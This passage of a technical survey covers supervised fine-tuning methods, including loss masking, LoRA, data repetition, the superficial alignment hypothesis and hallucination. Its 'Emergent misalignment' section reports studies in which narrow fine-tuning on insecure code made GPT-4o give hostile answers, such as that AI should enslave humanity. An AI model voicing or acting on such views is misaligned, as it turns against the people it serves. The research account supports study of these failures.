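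*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for masking the prompt. An assistant has to write responses, so loss on the prompt wastes part of the training signal, and the model may memorize prompts instead of learning to answer them. This is a particular worry with conversation logs, which can contain personal details. The argument against masking is strongest for long prompts with very short responses. If each example is an article followed by "yes" or "no", masking excludes nearly all the text from the loss, and the model can quickly memorize the answers.

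A mask can also exclude part of a response from the loss. In *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025), some training examples contain a wrong answer followed by a tag that marks it as unverified. Only the tag counts towards the loss, so the model learns to reject the answer without learning to write it.

Experiments that compare training data should keep the loss mask fixed. *MathShikkha* (2026) compares training on bare answers with training on worked solutions in Bangla. It uses the same response-only mask for both, so the mask can't explain the difference in results.

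### Training on the prompt as well

In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave prompt tokens the same weight as response tokens and masked only the template's fixed tokens. They trained Llama 2 7B on seven small datasets, four of which appear below. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of wins against text-davinci-003, and the benchmark score is an average over 18 tests.

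| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval, responses only | AlpacaEval, prompts too | Benchmarks, responses only | Benchmarks, prompts too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected by LESS for MMLU | 13,533 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 47.2 | 47.8 |
| Selected by LESS for BIG-Bench Hard | 13,533 | 36.2 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 49.2 |
| Selected from Dolly | 9,229 | 21.5 | 30.8 | 45.5 | 48.0 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 48.8 | 49.6 |

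The untuned model averaged 49.3 on the benchmarks, so the benefit there was mostly that the model lost less ability. The score that doubled in the first row started very low.

Shi and colleagues found that training on prompts helped most when prompts were long and responses short. It also helped more with smaller samples of the Tülu 2 data. However, prompts in all these samples were about ten times as long as responses, so the experiment doesn't show that small datasets benefit in general. Training on prompts did not improve the AlpacaEval score for LIMA, a tiny dataset with long responses.

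Less overfitting is a plausible explanation. The model trained on LIMA with loss on prompts had a higher loss on LIMA's responses than the one trained without it (1.45 against 1.37), but a lower loss on responses from Tülu 2 (1.17 against 1.32). A KL penalty was a poor substitute because it preserved the benchmark scores but cut the LIMA model's score on the stricter AlpacaEval 2 from 2.58 to 0.06, about the same as the untuned model's.

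Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave prompts and responses separate weights, λₚ and λᵣ:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\left[\lambda_p \sum_{i \in \text{prompt}} \log P_\theta(t_i \mid t_{<i}) + \lambda_r \sum_{i \in \text{response}} \log P_\theta(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right]$$

N is the number of tokens with a weight above zero. The usual loss has λₚ = 0 and λᵣ = 1. The researchers tried 35 pairs of weights between 0 and 1 on five models and three datasets, which took 525 training runs. The table gives the average of the best weights for each test.

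| Test | Best prompt weight | Best response weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| MMLU | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| MT-Bench | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.17 | 0.61 |

Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a prompt weight of up to 0.5 and a response weight of at least 0.5. Training with the best pair of weights for each model and dataset gave scores 6.55% higher on average than training with the usual loss. Six of the 15 gains were above 10%, and the other nine were below 5%. But they chose each best pair from 35 candidates using the same tests on which they reported the gain, so chance must have contributed.

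Their counts also support masking more strongly than the paper suggests. The best prompt weight was above zero in 43 of 75 combinations of model, dataset and test, which they take as evidence against ignoring the prompt. But 30 of the 35 pairs of prompt and response weights had a prompt weight above zero, so choosing pairs at random would give about 64. A prompt weight of zero was best in 32 of the 75 combinations, about three times as many as chance would predict. For Mistral 7B on Tülu 2, the best pair only multiplied the usual loss by a constant, so its 1.6% gain can't come from a better balance between prompt and response.

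Contrary to the earlier result, Chatterjee and colleagues found that higher prompt weights suited datasets with longer responses relative to their prompts, but their correlation is based on only three datasets.

Prompts may be more useful as training text in languages the model knows poorly. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 synthetic mathematics problems in nine languages. Including prompts in the loss raised average accuracy on five African languages from 29.7% to 31.8%. It helped in Yoruba, Swahili and Zulu, but masking the prompts worked better in Igbo, Hausa, English and French. These results are weak support for training on prompts, because the evaluation used only 250 questions per language and one run for each setting.

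Masking the prompt remains a reasonable default for ordinary chat data. Including prompt tokens in the loss is most worth testing when responses are only a few words long.

### Averaging the loss

A batch is the set of examples that the model processes before each update to its parameters. If a batch contains one response of 10 tokens and one of 990, averaging the loss over all 1,000 tokens gives the short response 1% of the weight. Averaging within each response first, then across the two, gives the short response half the weight, so each of its tokens counts 99 times as much as a token in the long response.

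When the loss is averaged over all tokens, long reasoning traces can far outweigh short answers and refusals. Averaging over examples instead keeps the short responses from losing influence, but it also increases the effect of any mistake in them.

Developers can end up with a mixture of the two by accident, because they often split a large batch into parts that fit in memory. If a program averages the loss within each part and then averages the results, a part with few response tokens gets as much weight as one with many. Ogundepo and colleagues followed Tülu 3 in summing the loss over tokens instead, which gives every token the same weight however the batch is split. But the sum grows with the number of tokens, so the learning rate has to account for that.

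### Packing examples together

Sequences in a batch normally need to be the same length, so the training code pads short ones with dummy tokens. Four examples of 100, 300, 600 and 1,000 tokens take up 4,000 positions after padding, half of which hold dummy tokens. Packing joins the three shorter examples end to end, so all four fit into two sequences of 1,000 tokens with no padding.

Attention is the operation through which a model uses earlier tokens to process the current one. In a packed sequence, unless attention is restricted, the model could use an unrelated recipe when processing a later response about tax. The loss mask doesn't prevent this, because it controls only which tokens the model learns to predict. A separate attention mask lets the token at position i use the token at position j only if j ≤ i and both belong to the same example. Programs usually restart the position numbers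 at each example too.

Some developers join all the training examples into one stream and sample stretches from it. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes using this method for iLLaDA, a model that fills in hidden tokens instead of generating text from left to right. Each stretch is 8,192 tokens long and can begin partway through an example. Developers of earlier models of this kind padded each response to the length of the longest in the batch. A packed batch can contain many more examples than sequences, which matters when comparing batch sizes between recipes.

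### Learning rate and batch size

The learning rate sets the size of each update. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, varied it together with the batch size on nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers work at Baseten, which runs AI models for customers, and they used data from four customers' tasks. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples.

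The best learning rate for training all the weights was about 0.00003, and it changed little with model size or batch size. Training with smaller batches reached a lower loss, partly because it allows more updates from the same examples, but the extra updates require more computation.

Most runs gradually lowered the learning rate towards the end of training. In a test with LoRA, this made little difference at moderate learning rates but a large difference at the highest, where runs with a constant rate became unstable.

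### When validation loss misleads

An epoch is one pass through the training data. When O'Neill and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models for up to eight epochs, validation loss reached its minimum by about the second epoch and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. However, the score from a judge model stayed level or improved through the eighth epoch.

These results are compatible because, as in the mixing experiments, validation loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the reference wording. Suppose a reference answer begins with "Certainly", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.3. After more training, the model nearly always begins with "Yes" and gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.001. The loss on that word rises from 1.2 to 6.9, although the model's answer may be just as good. Repetition makes a model more confident in its own wording, which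 sharply increases the loss wherever the reference differs.

Validation loss worked for choosing the learning rate and batch size. When O'Neill and colleagues varied only these settings, models with lower loss generally had higher judged scores. The loss was less reliable for comparing model families or deciding when to stop training.

The judged scores are also weak evidence because the developers had revised the training examples until they passed the same judge, so a model that memorized them would do well. On IFEval, which tests general instruction following, Qwen3 8B scored 0.78 before tuning, 0.73 after two epochs of training on one task, and 0.34 after eight. A developer who needs only that task might accept this loss, but it would be serious in a general assistant.

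### Repeating examples or adding new ones

O'Neill and colleagues found that replacing extra passes over 5,000 examples with 10,000 different examples lowered the validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reached the opposite conclusion for long reasoning traces. They trained base models for 51,200 updates of one example each and varied the number of different examples. The table gives average accuracy on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

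| Epochs | Different examples | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Validation loss rose with repetition here as well. Accuracy stopped improving at about the point where the model's top prediction matched nearly every token in the training responses. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using this match as a signal to stop training. The smallest model reached this point soonest and lost most of its accuracy gain with further repetition.

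Much of the improvement came from the model finishing more of its responses. OLMo 3 completed only 24% of them within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch, compared with about 89% after 32. If every unfinished response was wrong, accuracy on the finished ones fell from roughly 70% to 44%. This doesn't mean that the model's reasoning got worse, because it may have finished mainly the easier problems at first. But repetition seems to have taught it to reach an answer more than it taught it new mathematics.

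The two studies used different data and different measures, so neither refutes the other. The second also held the number of updates fixed, so it does not show that extra data is useless. Kopiczko and colleagues report that OLMo 3's developers trained for two epochs on over 2 million examples, while the much smaller LIMO reasoning set was repeated 15 times.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. LoRA, which most of the subliminal learning experiments used, instead adds a trained low-rank correction to each frozen weight matrix W:

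$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The constant α sets the scale of the correction. If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank, so LoRA trains r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, that is 524,288 instead of 16,777,216, or 3.1%. This saves memory, and computation is about 67% of that for full fine-tuning, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*.

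LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. In its *LoRA Primer*, Thinking Machines Lab recommends a rate about 10 times as high and warns that people often forget to change it. O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA's best rate was 0.001, about 33 times the rate for full fine-tuning. A poorly chosen rate can distort a comparison of the two methods. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe, LoRA scored 2.1 points below full fine-tuning at rates fixed in advance. But on validation data, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its fixed rate than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower.

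With tuned learning rates, full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA on validation loss in all 72 of O'Neill and colleagues' matched comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of the improvement. Ranks above 64 added almost nothing. These runs used only 5,000 examples, so they are weak evidence about much larger datasets. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA works worse when it adapts only the attention layers, even with the same number of trained parameters.

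Whether LoRA reduces forgetting is more disputed. Biderman and colleagues concluded in 2024 that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this for BERT, an older model for classifying text, trained on several tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA, but full fine-tuning had the higher final average, 64.5% against 59.5%.

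A fair test compares how much full fine-tuning and LoRA forget when they have learned the same amount. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) did this by teaching Qwen2.5 1.5B to answer questions it had got wrong. On MMLU, the two methods each fixed 168 answers, while full fine-tuning lost 188 previously correct answers and LoRA lost 176. On medical questions, LoRA lost more (286 against 264). *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced the 2024 result when it used only the learning rate that was best for learning. When it included lower rates, there was always a fully fine-tuned model that learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

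LoRA's protection therefore seems to come largely from changing the model less, which a lower learning rate can also achieve. However, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that even when LoRA and full fine-tuning score similarly, they leave weight matrices with very different structures.

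## The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA on a thousand examples to test what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means any training that turns a base model into an assistant, including SFT, preference training and RL.

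The case for the hypothesis is usually an argument with two premises:

1. Pretraining supplies the capability.
2. Very little further training is enough to bring it out.
3. Therefore, alignment training teaches format.

The conclusion does not follow from the second premise. Zhou and colleagues reasoned in the opposite direction, that if alignment is largely about style, a small set of examples should be enough. LIMA confirmed that prediction, but a small set could also be enough to change something other than style. Suppose a model recommends the cheapest of several products, and a few hundred demonstrations train it to recommend the most expensive. Both premises hold, since the training is brief and the model could already compare prices, but the training has changed the model's advice without changing its format.

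### Evidence that little is needed

Supporters cite as evidence that LIMA needed few examples and that LoRA can adapt a model by training less than 1% as many parameters as the model contains. They also cite methods that adapt a model without changing its weights.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how often tuning changes a model's choice of token. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and answer so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or belonged to refusals and warnings. Most words that carried facts were also the base model's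 first choice.

This count understates the change. The base model always continues an answer that the tuned model has begun, and the differences are largest in the first few tokens, which can shape the rest of the answer. Even if the differences were spread evenly, a rate of 22.3% would mean a different token every four or five positions. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) add in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that a few changes can still be complex. A weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

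Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from a prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and three worked examples, 1,011 tokens in total, before the user's request. The answers in the examples open by engaging with the question, give details in a numbered list where useful, and close with a friendly summary. In one example, the user asks for ways to torture a friend, and the answer offers sympathy and safer suggestions.

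GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including clarity, engagement and safety. URIAL raised Llama 2 7B's average from 2.90 to 4.33, a little below the 4.47 of Meta's chat version. With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than tuning. Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's SFT model, and Llama 2 70B scored 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for its chat version.

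Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18 when given worked examples in a plain style and no system prompt, so much of URIAL's gain probably came from matching the style the judges preferred. Lin and colleagues caution that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still require tuning.

Hewitt and colleagues did change the weights, but they used training data that seems to lack what instruction tuning needs. In one experiment, they trained on LIMA's responses with the instructions left blank. In others, they trained on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem for a given title. The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's answers to those of the same base model tuned normally on LIMA, so 50% would mean equal quality.

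| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The model trained on mathematics could explain how American states got their names, though its answers tended to end with four hash signs and a number, like the solutions in its training data. The chess model produced almost nothing but chess games.

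Training on responses with the instructions left blank cannot teach a model which response belongs to which request, so the base model must already have learned this. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by comparing the probability of the right response with that of a response to a different instruction. The Llama 2 base model favoured the right response 80.4% of the time, and the LIMA-tuned model 77.4%. The base model's problem is that it gives even higher probability to text that isn't a response.

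They also got Llama 2 7B to follow instructions with three handwritten rules and no training. The rules assign their own probability to each possible next token w, which a program multiplies by the base model's:

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)$$

One rule makes the end token more likely as the response grows, another shifts the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, and the third penalizes repetition. The model with all three rules won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing the end-token rule lowered its win rate to 10.4%, so ending responses at the right point accounts for much of the difference.

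These experiments are strong evidence that base models can already answer many kinds of request. Llama 2's results might be explained by instruction data in its pretraining text, but OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any, and OLMo's results are similar. However, the comparison model was only a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on a thousand examples, and the judge compared general answers rather than checking solutions.

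### Style levels off before accuracy does

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the supporting evidence came mostly from chat, where a change of style goes a long way. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of tasks with objective scores, including GSM8K and questions that require combining several facts. The score P rose as a power of the number of examples D:

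$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If b were 5, for instance, ten times as much data would multiply the score by about 1.6. No such law can hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but scores clearly kept improving beyond the first few examples.

The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 training examples, similar to Kung and Peng's finding that models learn valid labels almost immediately. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size.

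They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA | Accuracy, task data | Wins, LIMA | Wins, task data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions combining several facts | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that gave far more wrong answers. Ratings like those for LIMA and URIAL therefore cannot show whether a thousand examples bring out a model's mathematical ability.

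Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that capabilities are not learned entirely in pretraining. Their results refute the claim that a few examples are enough to reach a model's best score. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning created a new ability. A base model may already be able to reason through a problem, but unreliably, and fine-tuning on thousands of examples may make it more reliable.

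### Extracting the superficial part

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is style. A language model ends with an output layer, which turns the internal activity at each position into a score for every token. The researchers trained only this layer of the Llama 2 base model to match the token probabilities of Llama 2 Chat. This training can change which words the model chooses but not how it processes the context. They called what the model learned this way superficial knowledge.

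The table shows percentages on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are both true and informative.

| Version of Llama 2 | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 3.7 | 6.6 | 34 | 23 |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.9 | 17.7 | 41 | 50 |
| Base model tuned on LIMA | 5.8 | 11.4 | 42 | 51 |
| Base model with new output layer | 14.0 | 22.6 | 66 | 55 |
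| Chat version | 23.0 | 32.4 | 68 | 71 |

The new output layer recovered 58% of the chat version's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA. It also recovered all of its gain on tests of harmful and toxic requests. This fits a narrower version of the idea, the Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis, which *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) says attributes safety gains to small reorientations of decision directions.

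One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows how hard it is to separate style from reasoning. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, the model opened with "To find" and worked out the cost of each item correctly, but added the costs up to $894 instead of $694. The chat version got it right. Chen and colleagues attribute the final slip to missing deeper knowledge. But the base model made a more serious error by choosing the wrong method, and a change that they classify as restyling corrected it. Writing out the steps is a matter of format, but it also makes a correct answer more likely.

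### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute continues because the hypothesis never defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". They replace these terms with the length of a computer program. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the score:

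$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

If the program can also use a model with weights θ, whose size doesn't count, the complexity becomes

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task. A program that solves 90% of grade-school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it has to interpret English. With a language model available, a prompt might be enough. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model and simple with one.

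No method can calculate the shortest length in general, so the researchers wrote programs whose lengths are upper bounds. They based three kinds of program on the three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis. A program can contain a prompt, a set of examples with code to fine-tune on them, or a set of LoRA weights. Its length includes the Python script and this content, but not standard software libraries. The language model compresses the text. A token with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits, so the size of a stored example is its total loss in bits.

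Very short programs greatly improved accuracy on GSM8K. Without them, the base models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), most of which were the script, raised OLMo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%.

This measure also puts the earlier evidence on a common scale. Prompts gave the shortest programs, fine-tuning on a few examples gave better scores at medium lengths, and LoRA gave the longest programs. Counting changed weights can greatly overstate how much information tuning adds. For SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, storing the change at one bit per weight would take 3 billion bits, while the largest training set used fits into 30 million bits.

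Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond to Raghavendra and colleagues by arguing that the amount of information needed depends on the target score. A small program may reach a good score even if a slightly better score requires far more information, so their version of the hypothesis allows for continued improvement with more data. They also reject Chen and colleagues' test, because retraining the output layer gave longer programs and lower scores than other methods did. Another method may still easily add what retraining that layer fails to capture.

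Their most useful finding is that post-training (SFT and the stages that follow it) shortened the programs OLMo 3 7B needed for its best scores by a factor of hundreds or thousands. The base model needed a program of 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and 25 million bits to reach its best IFEval score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further benefit. Part of this reduction may simply reflect practice, since the post-training data included training material for both tests. Post-training also raised the best attainable scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K.

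The redefinition makes the hypothesis measurable but leaves out much of what people were arguing about. It sets no maximum program length or minimum score, so the same results can count for or against the hypothesis. The SmolLM3 base model needed a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of its own weights, to reach its best GSM8K score. The definition also requires these tasks to have high complexity without a model, but nobody has measured that complexity. Nor does it consider how hard it is to find a program. A small set of LoRA weights may come from training on hundreds of thousands of examples.

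Most importantly, the new version no longer mentions format. Program length measures how much information a change requires, not what kind of change it is. The rules of a newly invented card game fit into a few kilobytes, but they let a model do something it could not do before. A short program could also reverse a model's product recommendations.

### Rewiring or reweighting

Another way to test the first premise is to look inside the model before and after tuning. If tuning only brings out existing abilities, the tuned model should use the same internal components as the original. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, examined attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention. In their test, the prompt contradicts a fact the model has memorized. It states that the capital of Russia is Tokyo, then repeats the sentence up to the name of the city.

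The base versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B followed the false statement in 65% to 87% of cases, compared with 22% to 37% for the instruction-tuned versions. When a longer passage supported the same falsehood with invented evidence, all six models followed it in at least 88% of cases.

The researchers scored each head by how strongly it pushed the model towards one answer or the other, then compared the lists of the most important heads before and after tuning. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share eight heads, for example, have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. The researchers had decided in advance that an overlap above 0.6 would mean the same circuit and one below 0.3 a new circuit. The overlap ranged from 0.60 to 0.82. Connections between components overlapped less, from 0.39 to 0.61. Suppressing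 the five heads that contributed most to following the prompt made the base models follow it 31 to 83 percentage points less often, while suppressing random heads had almost no effect.

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning reweights an existing circuit. This supports the first premise for one simple skill in small models. It also shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, because tuning changed which of two sources a model relies on, which is a matter of content, without building a new circuit. The tuned models received the prompts as plain text without their chat templates, so their behaviour in ordinary use may differ. The result may also not extend to other skills. Pandere and colleagues cite one study in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for keeping track of objects, and another in which arithmetic used the same components but different connections.

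### Emergent misalignment

Training on a single coding task produced a much larger change. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. For instance, it said that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

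The effect depended on what the code implied about its writer. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the researchers trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. In the educational case, the model learned to write much the same insecure code, but as an honest answer to the user's request.

Several later studies trace the effect to something already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of directions in the internal activity of Qwen2.5 14B Instruct that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data have in common. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model without fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. The researchers tested only one model,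 but *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports the related result that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

Emergent misalignment therefore fits both premises of the argument. The harmful persona seems to exist before the narrow training, and 6,000 examples are enough to bring it out. But the training changed what the model recommends and whose interests it serves, which are not ordinarily considered matters of format. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that fine-tuning selects among the kinds of writer the model learned to imitate in pretraining, including malicious ones. That is a reasonable account of these results, but it stretches "formats" to cover character and goals. On that reading, alignment training could be superficial, in that it adds little to the model, and still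 determine whether the model is safe to use.

The form of the training data also matters, in a way the hypothesis does not predict. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning four open models on harmful data amplified internal features related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation. Training on synthetic instruction–response pairs reliably made models misaligned, but training on related human-written documents with the same content did not.

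It is also unclear which pretraining text is responsible. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining data differed in how it discussed AI. Some were much less misaligned than others at first, but all four became misaligned after narrow training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports, and their answers were similarly extreme.

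## Unfamiliar facts and hallucination

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining. But demonstrations often contain facts that the base model did not learn, since the person or model writing them may have information that the base model lacks. An unfamiliar example is a demonstration whose answer the base model did not learn in pretraining. Researchers worry that training on such examples makes a model hallucinate, which means stating something false as if it were true.

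### Testing what a model knows

A single wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks a fact, because the answer depends on the prompt and on chance. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) therefore collected 170 answers to each question from PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They wrote ten prompts per question, each with four worked examples of the same kind. For each prompt, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples.

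| Category | Result of the test | Share of questions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | All ten most probable answers are right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Some of the ten are right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | None of the ten is right, but a random sample is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
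| Unknown | All 170 answers are wrong | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

After fine-tuning on other questions, the model still answered at most 3.2% of the unknown ones correctly, so the category seems to capture missing knowledge fairly well. The method suits short answers, because a long response can mix facts from all four categories, and checking each fact is much harder.

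### The conjecture

John Schulman of OpenAI argued in a 2023 talk that SFT can teach a model to make things up. Goldberg (2023) laid out the argument in detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Suppose a demonstration answers a question about Benedict with "Hubbard County", which the base model doesn't know. The model may memorize the pair, which does little harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may learn more generally to give a plausible place name whether or not it knows the place. Gao's *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021) had already pointed out that a human demonstrator may know more than the model.

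Goldberg concluded that developers must use RL for questions a model answers from memory, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. A reader objected that InstructGPT's SFT models had hallucinated less than plain GPT-3. But that result came from tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, so it is weak evidence about recall.

### Accuracy as the model learns new facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested the conjecture by varying the share of unknown examples in a training set of fixed size and measuring accuracy on new questions. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. When half the training examples were unknown, accuracy was 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% after 50 epochs, by which time the model reproduced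 every training answer.

Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to a model whose training stopped at the peak, but it prevented most of the later decline. The unknown examples were therefore harmless until the model learned them. Gekhman and colleagues summarized the pattern with a linear formula:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. When half the training set is unknown, learning every unknown example lowers the predicted accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points, which is close to the observed drop.

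Accuracy fell even on well-known facts. A model trained only on unknown examples answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at its peak but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training set, so learning where a place is could lead a model to give a wrong answer about who founded a company.

Training on maybe-known facts gave an accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts, the most familiar group. Most of the benefit was on other maybe-known facts, where accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 60.1%. Both training sets had the same format, so the difference is evidence that SFT can make existing knowledge easier to use as well as teach a format.

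### Default answers to unfamiliar questions

Gekhman and colleagues mainly showed what happens to facts a model already has. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at questions that a model can't answer. Their explanation starts from the loss. A model that can't connect unfamiliar questions with their answers can still lower its loss by learning which responses are common among them. The best such "blind guess" is the single distribution P with the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar examples:

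$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here xᵢ is a question and sᵢ is its training response. With the SFT loss, the best guess gives each response a probability equal to how often it occurs. If half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions have the answer B and half have C, assigning each a probability of 0.5 results in a loss of 0.69 per example, compared with 1.39 for spreading the probability evenly over four letters.

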